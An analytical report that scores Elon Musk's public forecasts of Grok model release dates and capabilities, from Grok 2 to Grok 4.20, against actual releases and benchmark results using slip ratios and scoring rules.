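# Elon Musk's forecasts for Grok models and how they turned out

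## The Grok models and how a forecast can be scored

In early July 2024, Elon Musk wrote on X, his social network, that Grok 3 would come out at the end of the year. His company xAI was still preparing to train the AI model at the time. Paying subscribers first got access on 17 February 2025, 48 days late.

Since 2024, Musk has predicted the release dates and capabilities of one Grok model after another. Comparing each forecast with the actual release date or measured performance, from Grok 2 to Grok 5, gives some idea of how much weight his next one deserves. A fair comparison needs a few fixed rules, because many of the forecasts are loose enough that a friendly reader and a hostile one could score them in opposite ways.

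### The company and its models

Grok is a family of large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. The models power a chatbot available on X, on its own website and in apps. Musk and eleven researchers founded xAI, the company that developed Grok, in March 2023. xAI merged with X in March 2025, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026.

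Musk said in May 2026 that xAI would stop existing as a separate company and become SpaceXAI, according to CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*. In October 2026 SpaceXAI became SpaceX Super Intelligence, after President Trump told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) uses the short form, SpaceXSI. In this report, xAI means the company at every date. All of Musk's co-founders had left by the end of March 2026, so the people who build the models have changed a good deal, though Musk still makes the forecasts.

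| Model | Release |
|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 |
| Grok-1.5 | 15 May 2024 |
| Grok-2 | 20 August 2024 |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 |
| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 |

The table leaves out smaller and faster variants, such as Grok-2 mini, which came out six days before Grok-2 itself. On 6 December 2026, Grok 4.7 was still the newest model on general release, and Grok 5 was not out. Schock (2026), in *Grok 4.8*, reported that day that Grok 4.7's successor had no official date, price or benchmark results, only a teaser image in which an X user had spotted a pale "9".

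### From pretraining to release

The first and largest stage of building a model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Pretraining can't start until the company has the chips and the data, and either can cause delays. The Decoder's *Elon Musk promises "world's most powerful AI by every metric by December"* (2024) reports that Musk attributed part of Grok 2's delay to the slow work of removing other language models' output from the training data. For Grok 3, xAI first had to build its own cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

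A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Engineers therefore train it on worked examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and gets a reward for good answers or completed work. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), that model received extra training on top of Grok 4.5's, then SFT on examples that Grok 4.5 had generated and other models had checked, then RL on tasks such as coding, office work and computer-aided design. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a new, larger base model and a longer RL run, weighted towards problems that take many hours to complete. RL is probably the hardest stage to schedule, since engineers have to judge when test scores have risen far enough.

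Testing overlaps with training. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reported that staff at the two companies tried out Grok 4.5 while RL was still improving it. Grok's developer also checks what a model can do and whether its safeguards work, and may first release the model to a small share of users.

A delay at any of these stages delays the ones after it. Around 10 November 2026, for example, Musk announced that Grok 4.8's "Training (aka pre-training) is done", in a post quoted in The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*. He also mentioned extensive cleaning of the SFT data and a complete rewrite of the software for RL and for running the model, "which took some extra time". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) noted that he gave no general release date, and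 nearly four weeks later there was still none. So when Musk says a model has finished training, most of the steps that tend to go wrong may still be ahead.

The last step, releasing the model, is largely Musk's decision. VentureBeat pointed out at the time that xAI shipped Grok 3 before its training was complete. By contrast, Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* recalls that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could take a long time between training a model and releasing it. Unlike a weather forecaster, Musk can influence whether his forecast comes true. He can meet a date by releasing an unfinished model or miss it by waiting for a better one, so it makes sense to judge dates and abilities together.

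### Scoring a date

In this report, a date forecast is a public statement by Musk himself that gives a time by which people will be able to use a particular model. A vague time is read as its last day, so "August" means 31 August and "end of year" means 31 December. "By December" also means 31 December, though some readers would take it to mean 30 November. These readings are generous so that a miss is a miss on any reasonable view.

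Musk often gives a later date once the earlier one has become unrealistic. The main score uses the first target, the earliest release date he gave in public for that model. Scoring the last target would make almost any forecaster look accurate, because by then the model is nearly ready for release. The later targets should also be scored separately, each counted from the day he gave it, because they show whether he becomes more cautious after a miss.

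A model's release date is the first day any paying member of the public could use it, even as a beta for subscribers. Epoch AI's *Grok 3*, a page in a research group's catalogue of models, gives 9 April 2025 as the release date, apparently because xAI opened the model to outside developers that month. Using that date, the forecast from July 2024 missed by 99 days, compared with 48 days using the date subscribers got access. Testing by company staff does not count as a release, and neither does an unannounced trial, such as the two weeks in November 2025 when xAI ran Grok 4.1 on part of its live traffic.

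Three numbers then describe each forecast. The horizon is the number of days from the forecast to the target, and the slip is the number of days from the target to the release. The slip ratio compares the wait with the promise:

slip ratio = (days from forecast to release) ÷ (days from forecast to target) = 1 + slip ÷ horizon

A ratio of 1 means the model was exactly on time, 2 means it took twice as long as forecast, and anything below 1 means it was early.

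For example, the maker of an invented model, Grok X, promises on 1 March to release it by the end of April, so the target is 30 April and the horizon is 60 days. The model comes out on 14 June. The slip is 45 days, the whole wait is 105 days, and the slip ratio is 105 ÷ 60 = 1.75. If the maker had given a new date of 8 June on 1 June, that second forecast would have a horizon of 7 days, a slip of 6 days and a slip ratio of 13 ÷ 7, or about 1.86. The second forecast would be off by far fewer days but slightly worse in proportion to its horizon, so neither number is enough alone. Ratios from very short horizons also need care, because a single extra day changes them a lot.

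A forecast date is "met" if the release came on or before the target and "late" if it came after. A forecast is also late if the target has passed and xAI is still working on the model, and the slip grows every day. Leaving such cases out until the model appears would make the record look better than it is, because the longest delays would be missing. "Never released" is for models that xAI dropped or skipped, such as Grok-1.5V, a version that could read images, which the company announced in April 2024 but never released to the public. A forecast whose target is still ahead is "not yet due".

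### Scoring a claim about ability

A capability claim is a statement about what a model can or will be able to do. Some are easy to check, such as a claim that a model will beat a named rival on a named test. Others are too vague for any measurement to settle, such as Musk's statement in his July 2024 post that Grok 3 "should be really something special" (quoted in Rolling Out, 2024).

A claim "held" if, on the best available evidence, the model did what he said by the date he gave. It "partly held" if it was true on some reasonable measures and false on others, or became true well after the date. It "failed" if the evidence was clearly against it. The fourth verdict, "cannot be tested", counts neither for nor against him, though a forecaster who makes many untestable claims has told the public less than it may have seemed.

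This report compares each Grok model with the rival models that people could use on the day it came out. A model that would have led the field in spring may well be in fourth place by autumn, so anyone forecasting that a model will be the best has to allow for rivals' progress.

### Hedges and percentages

Musk often hedges his dates. In a podcast interview in July 2024, he said, "We're hoping to release Grok-3 by December", as Fortune (2024) reported. In August he told another podcaster that the model would "hopefully" be out that year, "if we're lucky". This report gives a hedged date the same verdict as any other and notes the hedge beside it, because excluding every hedged forecast would remove much of the record and ignoring the hedges would treat hopes as promises. A miss after "hopefully" therefore counts somewhat less than a miss after a flat statement.

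Assigning a percentage to "hopefully" would be false precision, because one speaker may mean even odds by it and another near certainty. A rough way to check whether the hedges carry any information is to see whether the hedged forecasts missed more often, or by more, than the unhedged ones.

Forecasts stated as percentages raise a different problem, because a single outcome can't show whether a figure such as 10% was right. Musk gave Grok 5 a 10% chance of being artificial general intelligence (AGI), by his working definition an AI that can do anything a human with a computer can do. Either result would be consistent with that forecast, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. With many forecasts from the same person, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen.

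The usual tool is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a forecast of 10%:

no AGI: (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01; AGI: (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81

A lower score is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. Over many forecasts, people get the best average score by stating the chances they really believe in, provided those beliefs are sound. A score on one forecast is very weak evidence of how good the forecaster is. A sceptic who had put the chance of AGI at 1% would get 0.0001 if there were no AGI, which is better than the 0.01 for a forecast of 10%, but that gap is too small to show that the sceptic knew more.

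### What a test score can show

Checking a claim about a model's capabilities requires a measurement. Most measurements of AI models are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a way of scoring them. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark that comes up often with Grok, has about 2,500 questions written by experts across many academic subjects.

Companies publish detailed benchmark results when they release a model, but they choose the tests and the settings. When xAI presented Grok 3, an OpenAI employee objected that xAI's chart used Grok's most frequent answer out of 64 tries but didn't do the same for the rival OpenAI model. For Grok 4.7, SpaceXAI led with CursorBench, a test from Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had bought the month before. SpaceXAI also reported that Grok 4.7 scored 38.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long computer tasks, up from 20.3% for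 Grok 4.6. The new model ran at a higher effort setting, though, so some of the gain may come from letting it think for longer. Company results are not always flattering, and Grok 4.6 came first on only three of the ten tests in SpaceXAI's own table. Such results are fairly good evidence that a new Grok is better than the last one, but weaker evidence that it beats a competitor.

Independent testers run the models themselves. The best-known independent score for Grok is probably the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks into one score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the index uses nine tests, run under the same conditions for every model, and gives a quarter of the weight each to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. When the index moved to version 5 in October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put 60% of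 the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on them.

Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests in its index, so only scores from the same version can be compared. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reported that the best score fell from 73 to 50 in January 2026 because the index had swapped some of its tests. Grok 4.6 scored 61 in Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026), published on 12 August, but 44 about six weeks later in am730's *SpaceXAI推新AI模型Grok4.7 稱價格為對手一半* (2026). On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had added harder tests and dropped one that the top models had nearly solved. Scores within a version also depend on the effort setting. On version 5, Artificial Analysis found that Anthropic's Claude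 Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at the maximum.

The third kind of evidence is votes by users. On Chatbot Arena, a public site, people put a question to two unnamed models and pick the answer they like better, and the site uses large numbers of these votes to rate the models. Grok 3 did very well there at its release, according to VentureBeat. The votes cover ordinary questions that exams leave out, and voters cannot favour a brand because they do not know which model is which. But a confident, friendly answer can win while being wrong, so a high ranking supports a claim that users prefer Grok but is weak evidence that Grok knows more physics than a graduate student.

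## Grok 2 and Grok 3: "most powerful AI" by December 2024

Musk's safest forecast of 2024 was about a model that already existed. On Monday 11 March he wrote on X that xAI would open-source Grok "this week", as SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI to open-source its Grok language model* (2024) reported. Open-sourcing a language model, in the loose sense common in the industry, means publishing its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. xAI published the weights of Grok-1 on Sunday 17 March, under a licence that allows commercial use. Counting Sunday as the last day of the week, Musk had given xAI six days, and it released the weights on time.

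Musk kept that promise, but it was much easier to keep than a release date for a new model. Subscribers had been using Grok-1 since November 2023, so releasing the weights was mostly a matter of deciding to upload them.

### Grok 2 moves from May to August

According to The Decoder, xAI originally scheduled Grok 2 for May 2024, and Musk then postponed it until August. The May date may have referred to training rather than release. Musk spoke on X on 8 April with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. BusinessLIVE's *Musk predicts AI will overtake smartest humans in 2025* (2024) reported that he expected xAI to finish training the next Grok by May. Fine-tuning and testing come after training, so he wasn't quite promising a release in May.

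The score depends heavily on whether May was a release date or only a training target. If it was a release date, the horizon was 53 days, the slip was 81 days and the slip ratio was about 2.5. If it was a training target, Musk gave the first release target around 1 July, when he wrote that Grok 2 "comes out in August". Subscribers got the model on 20 August, 11 days before the end of the month, which makes the ratio about 0.8. The August forecast is fairer to score because it was plainly about a release. It was also easier to make, since xAI was already fine-tuning and debugging Grok 2 by 10 July, according to The Decoder.

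Musk gave two explanations for the slow progress. In April he told Tangen that a lack of advanced chips was hampering the training, which needed about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100s. In July he talked about data instead, in reply to a video in which Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, explained that many models train on the output of OpenAI's models, according to Neowin's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 due in August, Grok 3 by end*. "It takes a lot of work to purge LLMs from the Internet training data," Musk wrote, in a post that Nordot quoted, and promised that Grok 2 would be "a giant improvement in this regard".

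Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true. By then the web contained a lot of text written by chatbots, and a model trained on it can pick up another company's phrases and mistakes. But outsiders can't tell how long the cleaning took. Musk admitted in 2026 that xAI had trained Grok partly on the output of OpenAI's models, so xAI either didn't remove all such text or didn't keep removing it.

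Musk lowered his forecast for Grok 2 as its release approached. In March 2024, he said it would outperform OpenAI's GPT-4, according to The Decoder. In July, he told the psychologist Jordan Peterson in an interview that it should be "on par or close to GPT-4", as Dataconomy (2024) reported. Both targets were modest, since GPT-4 was 17 months old when Grok 2 came out. His forecast for Grok 3 was much bolder.

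### Grok 3 misses the end of 2024

Neowin reproduced Musk's first post giving a date for Grok 3, and its date stamp is 1 July 2024. The post named the end of the year, so the horizon was 183 days. Subscribers got the model 48 days after the target:

slip ratio = (183 + 48) ÷ 183 = 231 ÷ 183 ≈ 1.26

Grok 3 took about a quarter longer than Musk had forecast. That is a fairly small miss, given that xAI had not yet begun training the model or finished building the computer it would be trained on.

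In the Peterson interview, Musk said he expected training to take three or four months, followed by fine-tuning and bug fixing, and aimed to release Grok 3 by December. On 22 July he announced that training had begun at xAI's new data centre in Memphis, and wrote that the site gave xAI a clear advantage in training "the world's most powerful AI by every metric by December this year". That sentence refers only to training, but he had just given Peterson the same target for release, so it is reasonable to hold him to a release by then. The slip ratio from 22 July is about 1.3, or 1.6 if "by December" means by 30 November.

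Musk's two posts on X gave the date without hedging. He was noticeably more cautious in long interviews, saying "hoping" in July and then "hopefully" and "if we're lucky" to the podcaster Lex Fridman in August. The posts probably reached more people than the interviews.

Fortune reported that xAI brought the Memphis cluster, called Colossus, online over the Labor Day weekend, which ended on 2 September. Musk had said six weeks earlier that training was under way, so the early work presumably ran on only part of the machine. He had estimated that training would take three or four months. Counting from the start of September, it would end in December or early January, with no time left for fine-tuning, so the end of 2024 was probably already out of reach. This is an inference from the dates, though, and it could be wrong if xAI made enough progress in August.

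xAI had not released Grok 3 by the end of 2024. VOI's *XAI Failed To Launch AI Grok 3 Model On Time* found no sign of a coming launch and no explanation for the delay. The only clue was a mention of "Grok 2.5" that Tibor Blaho, who posts about AI leaks on X, had spotted in the code of xAI's website. Interconnects pointed out that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had not reached users yet either.

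Musk gave a new date on 13 February 2025, telling a conference in Dubai by video that Grok 3 would come out in "about a week or two", according to Business Day's *Grok 3 about to be released, says Musk* (2025). xAI launched it four days later, in a live stream on X on the night of 17 February. The slip ratio of 0.29 is very good, but the forecast was closer to an announcement, because xAI was already in the final stages of development and probably had the launch planned.

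| Forecast | Made | Target | What happened | Slip in days | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 weights "this week" | 11 March 2024 | 17 March 2024 | 17 March 2024 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Grok 2 in August | about 1 July 2024 | 31 August 2024 | 20 August 2024 | −11 | 0.82 |
| Grok 3 at "end of year" | 1 July 2024 | 31 December 2024 | 17 February 2025 | 48 | 1.26 |
| Grok 3 "by December" | 22 July 2024 | 31 December 2024 | 17 February 2025 | 48 | 1.30 |
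| Grok 3 in "a week or two" | 13 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 17 February 2025 | −10 | 0.29 |

The 48-day figure may slightly understate the delay, because xAI's launch post, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), presented only an early preview. Counting to the release of the finished model would give a longer delay.

### Was it the most powerful AI "by every metric"?

Musk's claim varied in strength. He told Peterson that Grok 3 "should be the most powerful AI in the world at that point". In his post of 22 July he dropped the "should" and added "every metric". In Dubai he spoke only of xAI's tests so far, in which he said Grok 3 was "outperforming anything that's been released, that we're aware of". He added that at times he found it "scary smart", a phrase quoted in the headline of Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says xAI’s ‘Scary Smart’ Next Model Chatbot Coming in Weeks* (2025). Beebom's *Elon Musk Unveils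 Grok 3; Reasoning Model Beats o3-mini and DeepSeek R1* reports that he called it the "smartest AI on Earth" at the launch.

A single lost test is enough to sink "every metric", and there was one in xAI's own launch post. The company compared Grok 3, with its reasoning mode switched off, to four rivals on eight benchmarks. These are six of them:

| Benchmark | Grok 3 | Best rival in xAI's table |
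|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 52.2% | 39.2% (DeepSeek-V3) |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 75.4% | 65.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.0% | 40.2% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 79.9% | 79.1% (Gemini 2.0 Pro) |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 73.2% | 72.7% (Gemini 2.0 Pro) |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 43.6% | 44.3% (Gemini 2.0 Pro) |

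Grok 3 came first on every benchmark except SimpleQA, where it scored 0.7 points below Google's model. Its leads in mathematics, science and programming were large, but those on MMLU-Pro and MMMU were under one point. The "every metric" claim was therefore false, though only narrowly if one accepts xAI's choice of metrics and rivals.

That choice matters because the strongest rivals in February 2025 were reasoning models. A reasoning model spends seconds or minutes working through a problem before it answers, which usually makes it much better at mathematics and code. OpenAI had o1 and o3-mini, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had R1. Grok 3 also had a reasoning mode, called "Think". According to the summary of xAI's results in *Grok 3 Scales Up*, the reasoning versions of Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini outperformed o3-mini at its high-effort setting. But xAI had let its own models use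 a large, unspecified amount of computation.

The best-known dispute about the launch concerned one of these comparisons, on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition held days before. xAI's headline score for Grok 3 was 93.3%, counting its most frequent answer out of 64 tries, a method known as consensus@64. This method raises scores considerably, because a model that finds the right answer in 30 tries and spreads the other 34 over many different wrong answers gets full marks for a problem it would fail more than half the time on a single try. According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, an OpenAI employee objected that xAI had set this score beside a single-try score of 86.6% for o3-mini at high effort. With one try each, Grok 3 scored 77.3% and Grok 3 mini 82%, both below o3-mini. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI,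 replied that OpenAI had presented results in the same way. Data Phoenix was not convinced, because OpenAI had given the 64 tries to its older model, o1, to show that the newer one could beat it with a single try. The objection seems right. xAI did publish the single-try scores, but its comparison made Grok 3 appear to beat o3-mini on a test where it scored lower when both had one try.

This test gives another reason to doubt Musk's claim about the most powerful AI in the world. With one try each, the model scored lower than the smaller model in the same family.

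xAI also left out models such as o3, a larger relative of o3-mini that OpenAI had announced but not released. Interconnects noted that o3's announced scores were clearly higher than Grok 3's. o3 doesn't count against "anything that's been released", or in a comparison with the models people could use on launch day, but it does count against "smartest AI on Earth" if that phrase is taken literally. Interconnects also complained that xAI had shown only four evaluations of its language models on launch night, whereas DeepSeek and Google had published 10 to 20 for their reasoning models. It thought Grok 3 would very likely lose to its peers in some categories.

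Users' votes were kinder. On Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena, an early version of Grok 3 under the codename "chocolate" reached a rating of 1402 and led every category. Interconnects put its lead over the next model at about 20 points. The site rates models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess, and under the usual Elo formula a lead that size means winning about 53% of head-to-head votes:

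1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−20/400)) ≈ 0.53

Grok 3's first place was real but narrow. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro had also led every category a few weeks earlier. Interconnects added that the votes tend to favour models that rarely refuse requests, and xAI was aiming to build such a model.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, had early access to Grok 3 and tried it for about two hours on 17 February, before its launch that night. Interconnects quoted his conclusion that its Think mode was around the level of o1-pro, the strongest OpenAI model on sale, and slightly better than DeepSeek-R1. He called this incredible for a team that had started from scratch about a year earlier, but warned that two hours allowed only a quick check. His judgment, which amounts to a tie for first place, is probably the best short summary of where the model stood.

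Fuller independent tests had to wait until outside developers got access in April. Epoch AI ranked Grok 3 sixth of the 102 models it was tracking at that point. That ranking is somewhat harsh, because rivals had had seven more weeks to release new models. Epoch measured Grok 3 at 68% on GPQA, about seven points below the 75.4% in xAI's launch post, according to Epoch AI's *Grok-3 mini*. Differences in how testers word the questions and count the answers can produce a gap like that. Even 68% is above the best rival score in xAI's table, though the two figures come from different testers. Epoch's combined index also puts Grok 3 mini slightly ahead of Grok 3, at 140 to 137.

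These tests probably left out the strongest version of Grok 3. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 3 Reasoning Beta* lists no index score for the reasoning version, which Musk's boldest claims depended on, so most of the evidence about it comes from xAI and from people who tried it in the chatbot.

On these results, Musk's forecast of "the world's most powerful AI by every metric by December" failed. Grok 3 was not out in December, and when it was released it did not lead on every metric. His milder claims, to Peterson, in Dubai and at the launch, partly held. Among the models people could use on 17 February, Grok 3 was the strongest non-reasoning model on most published tests, and with reasoning it was one of several at the top.

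Musk also said that Grok 3 would be "a big leap forward", according to VOI, and he was right. On the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, Epoch AI measured 89% for Grok 3, against 64% for xAI's December 2024 update of Grok-2. Interconnects observed that xAI had reached this level only about 19 months after its incorporation. Musk predicted Grok's improvement more reliably than its standing among rivals.

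### The promises made at the launch

Musk and xAI made new promises with the release, mostly about features. Musk said a voice mode would follow within a week, and xAI began giving it to paying subscribers on 23 February, six days after the launch.

In the launch post, xAI also promised outside developers access to both the standard and the reasoning models "in the coming weeks" through an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests to a model. xAI opened the API on 9 April, seven weeks after the post, which stretches "the coming weeks" but does not plainly break the promise. However, the missing score at Artificial Analysis suggests that the full reasoning version of Grok 3 never became available through the API. The promise, which was the company's rather than Musk's own, partly held.

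"Big Brain", a mode meant to put even more computation into hard problems, never reached the public. In at least one case, users got more than xAI had offered. It opened Grok 3 to non-paying users on 20 February for what it called a short time, and never withdrew the access.

At the Grok 3 launch, Musk said xAI would open-source Grok 2 in the coming months, a promise he partly kept. Six months later, in August 2025, xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, a later version of the same model. People could download it, but the licence restricted commercial use, so it was not strictly open source and was less free than Grok-1. xAI had already released Grok 4 by then, and a model from the previous year had little commercial value left to protect.

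That same month Musk said that Grok 3 would be open-sourced in about six months, which, read generously, means by the end of February 2026. 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a short write-up of a Reddit discussion, noted a year after the promise that xAI had still not done it. That is weak evidence by itself, but Epoch AI's catalogue also lists Grok 3 as a closed-weights model, and on 6 December 2026 xAI's public collection of weights still held only Grok-1 and Grok-2. By that date the release was 281 days late, with a slip ratio of about 2.5 and still rising.

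This is the longest delay among Musk's forecasts for these three models, and the hardest to explain by engineering problems. xAI has had the weights since 2025, and it uploaded Grok-1 only six days after the promise to do so. It may have commercial or legal reasons for holding Grok 3 back, but Musk could have considered those before he named a date.

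## Grok 3.5, Grok 4 and Grok 4.20: forecasts of a few weeks

In the year after Grok 3 launched, Musk forecast that Grok 3.5, Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 were each a few weeks away, and only the forecast for Grok 4 came true. His last forecast for Grok 3, made four days before the launch, was also correct. Forecasts should get more reliable as a model nears completion, because fewer things are left to go wrong.

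### Grok 3.5 "next week"

Musk said in early April 2025, while streaming the video game Path of Exile, that Grok 3.5 was coming "soonish" with "a lot of significant upgrades", according to Republic World's *Elon Musk Hints Grok 3.5 With 'Significant Upgrades' Is Coming Soon* (2025). This forecast can't be scored because "soonish" sets no deadline.

On 29 April Musk was much more specific. *Musk teases Grok 3.5, AI model that reasons from ‘first principles’* (Buntz, 2025) reported his forecast that subscribers to SuperGrok, xAI's paid plan, would get the model "next week". The 29th was a Tuesday, so "next week" ended on Sunday 11 May, a horizon of 12 days. The promise was also modest, because Musk was offering only an early beta to paying subscribers, who would have put up with some faults.

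On 11 May, the last day he could have met his earlier forecast, Musk wrote, "3.5 is still too rough around the edges. Needs another week or so." LatestLY's *Grok 3.5 Launch Delayed by xAI* (2025) covered the post from India, where it was already 12 May. If "a week or so" is read generously as two weeks, the second target was 25 May, which xAI also missed.

In June Musk wrote of "Grok 3.5 (maybe we should call it 4)" in a post that LatestLY quoted. He said xAI would use the model's advanced reasoning to rewrite all of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors. On 27 June, according to Teslarati, he wrote that the model would be called Grok 4 and would come out just after 4 July, once xAI had done another big training run for a specialised coding model.

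Musk gave two reasons for the delay, first the rough edges and then the coding run. TestingCatalog, a site that tracks unreleased AI features, suggested a third, that xAI was probably reassessing how Grok 3.5 would compare with the major new models OpenAI and Google had released. That is a guess, but it fits with what Musk said, because whether a model is too rough to release depends partly on what people can already get elsewhere.

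### Late, or never released?

xAI never released a model called Grok 3.5. If Grok 4 is the same model under a new name, subscribers got it on 9 July, 59 days after the first target:

slip ratio = (12 + 59) ÷ 12 = 71 ÷ 12 ≈ 5.9

If it is a different model, the verdict is "never released" and there is no slip ratio to calculate.

The best evidence that Grok 3.5 and Grok 4 are the same model is that Musk was still using both names for it in June. But xAI kept working on the model for two months after the first promise, so the version released in July may have been quite different from the one subscribers would have tried in May. Geekflare's *Grok 4 Launching Tomorrow, Musk Confirms* treated Grok 3.5 as a skipped release, "previously promised but never made it".

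Counting it as late seems fairer. Someone who heard "next week" in April mostly wanted to know when a better Grok would arrive, and one arrived in July. Not counting it as late would also let a company reduce its average delay by renaming late models. The forecast was wrong either way, and the choice affects only the size of the miss.

Grok 3 came out 48 days late on a forecast made six months ahead, while Grok 3.5 was 59 days late on a forecast made 12 days ahead. The wait for Grok 3.5 was 5.9 times as long as Musk had forecast. That ratio is less certain than the 59-day delay, because it would be 7.1 if "next week" meant Friday 9 May.

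### Rocket engines and electrochemistry

In his April post, Musk also claimed that Grok 3.5 could answer technical questions about rocket engines and electrochemistry by reasoning from "first principles", that is, by working out answers from basic physics and chemistry instead of repeating what someone has written. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Grok 3.5 will provide answers that aren't from internet* highlighted the boldest part of the claim, that the answers would not come from internet sources.

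This claim cannot be tested. The public never got access to Grok 3.5, and Musk named no set of questions that would settle the claim for Grok 4. It's also nearly impossible to prove that an answer appears nowhere on the internet. A fair test would have been easy to set up, for example by asking rocket engineers for problems they had solved at work and never published.

A later statement by Musk makes the claim look exaggerated. The News International's *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4.2 public beta with rapid learning AI model* reported that in early 2026 he said Grok 4.20 was "starting to correctly answer open-ended engineering questions". Open-ended questions are harder than ones with a single right answer, so the two statements don't directly contradict each other. But if Grok was only starting to do this in 2026, it was probably not much use to a rocket engineer in May 2025.

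### Grok 4 comes out on time

Musk presented Grok 4 in a livestream late on 9 July 2025, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), and people could use it immediately. That was five days after 4 July, which fits the ordinary meaning of "just after".

The phrase doesn't set an exact deadline. Allowing a week after the holiday gives a target of 11 July and a horizon of 14 days. The model came out after 12 days, so the slip ratio is 0.86. On a stricter reading, with a target of 5 July, it was four days late and the ratio is 1.5. The first reading is more natural, so the verdict is "met".

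This forecast held after the previous two had failed, partly because the model was already 47 days overdue by 27 June and xAI had had plenty of extra time to fix it. xAI may also have kept the date by postponing part of the work. It released a separate coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, on 28 August. If that came from the "big run" Musk had mentioned, Grok 4 was released without the part he had said it still needed.

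### Grok 4.20 misses Christmas

Grok 4.20, which Musk also called Grok 4.2, was an update to Grok 4 that followed Grok 4.1. In autumn 2025 Musk said it "might be ready by Christmas". On 7 December he made a slightly later but more definite forecast, posting that "Grok 4.20 is coming out in 3 or 4 weeks" (quoted in Çelebi, 2025, *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.20 release in 3-4 weeks*). That meant a release by 4 January 2026. ChainCatcher's *Musk* (2025) reports that by 10 December he was saying about three weeks, so the target had moved forward to about 31 December.

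The public beta opened on 17 February 2026, exactly a year after the launch of Grok 3. Musk called it a "release candidate", the usual name for a version that is ready unless testers find serious faults, and told users that they had to select it specifically, as LatestLY's *Grok 4.2 Release Candidate Public Beta Now Available* reported. From the post of 7 December:

slip ratio = (28 + 44) ÷ 28 = 72 ÷ 28 ≈ 2.6

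| Forecast | Made | Target | Release | Slip in days | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3.5 "next week" | 29 April 2025 | 11 May 2025 | never, or 9 July 2025 as Grok 4 | none, or 59 | none, or 5.92 |
| Grok 3.5 in "another week or so" | 11 May 2025 | 25 May 2025 | never, or 9 July 2025 as Grok 4 | none, or 45 | none, or 4.21 |
| Grok 4 just after 4 July | 27 June 2025 | 11 July 2025 | 9 July 2025 | −2 | 0.86 |
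| Grok 4.20 "by Christmas" | autumn 2025 | 25 December 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 54 | about 2.4 |
| Grok 4.20 in "3 or 4 weeks" | 7 December 2025 | 4 January 2026 | 17 February 2026 | 44 | 2.57 |
| Grok 4.20 in about three weeks | 10 December 2025 | 31 December 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 48 | 3.29 |

The ratio for Christmas assumes that Musk made the forecast around 17 November, when xAI released Grok 4.1. An earlier date would lower the ratio. Christmas was the first target, so the 54-day miss is the main score for Grok 4.20, though "might be ready" is a very weak forecast. The missed forecast in his 7 December post is more telling, because he made it without a hedge when a version of the model was already running outside the company.

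Treating the beta as the release also makes Musk's forecast look more accurate. LLMBase's *Grok 4.20*, a catalogue page, lists 10 March as the release date. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a blog post from a company that sells to Tesla owners, reports a second beta on 3 March and a full release that Musk announced on 18 March. Counting to 18 March, his 7 December forecast was 73 days late, and the wait was 3.6 times as long as he predicted.

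Musk promised weekly improvements during the beta, saying this version of Grok could "learn rapidly". Aigazine described a process in which xAI collects users' feedback, updates the model and checks the new version against the old one before releasing it, rather than the model teaching itself. Musk also said the beta would end in mid-March, and it ended at about that time.

### The Alpha Arena trading contest

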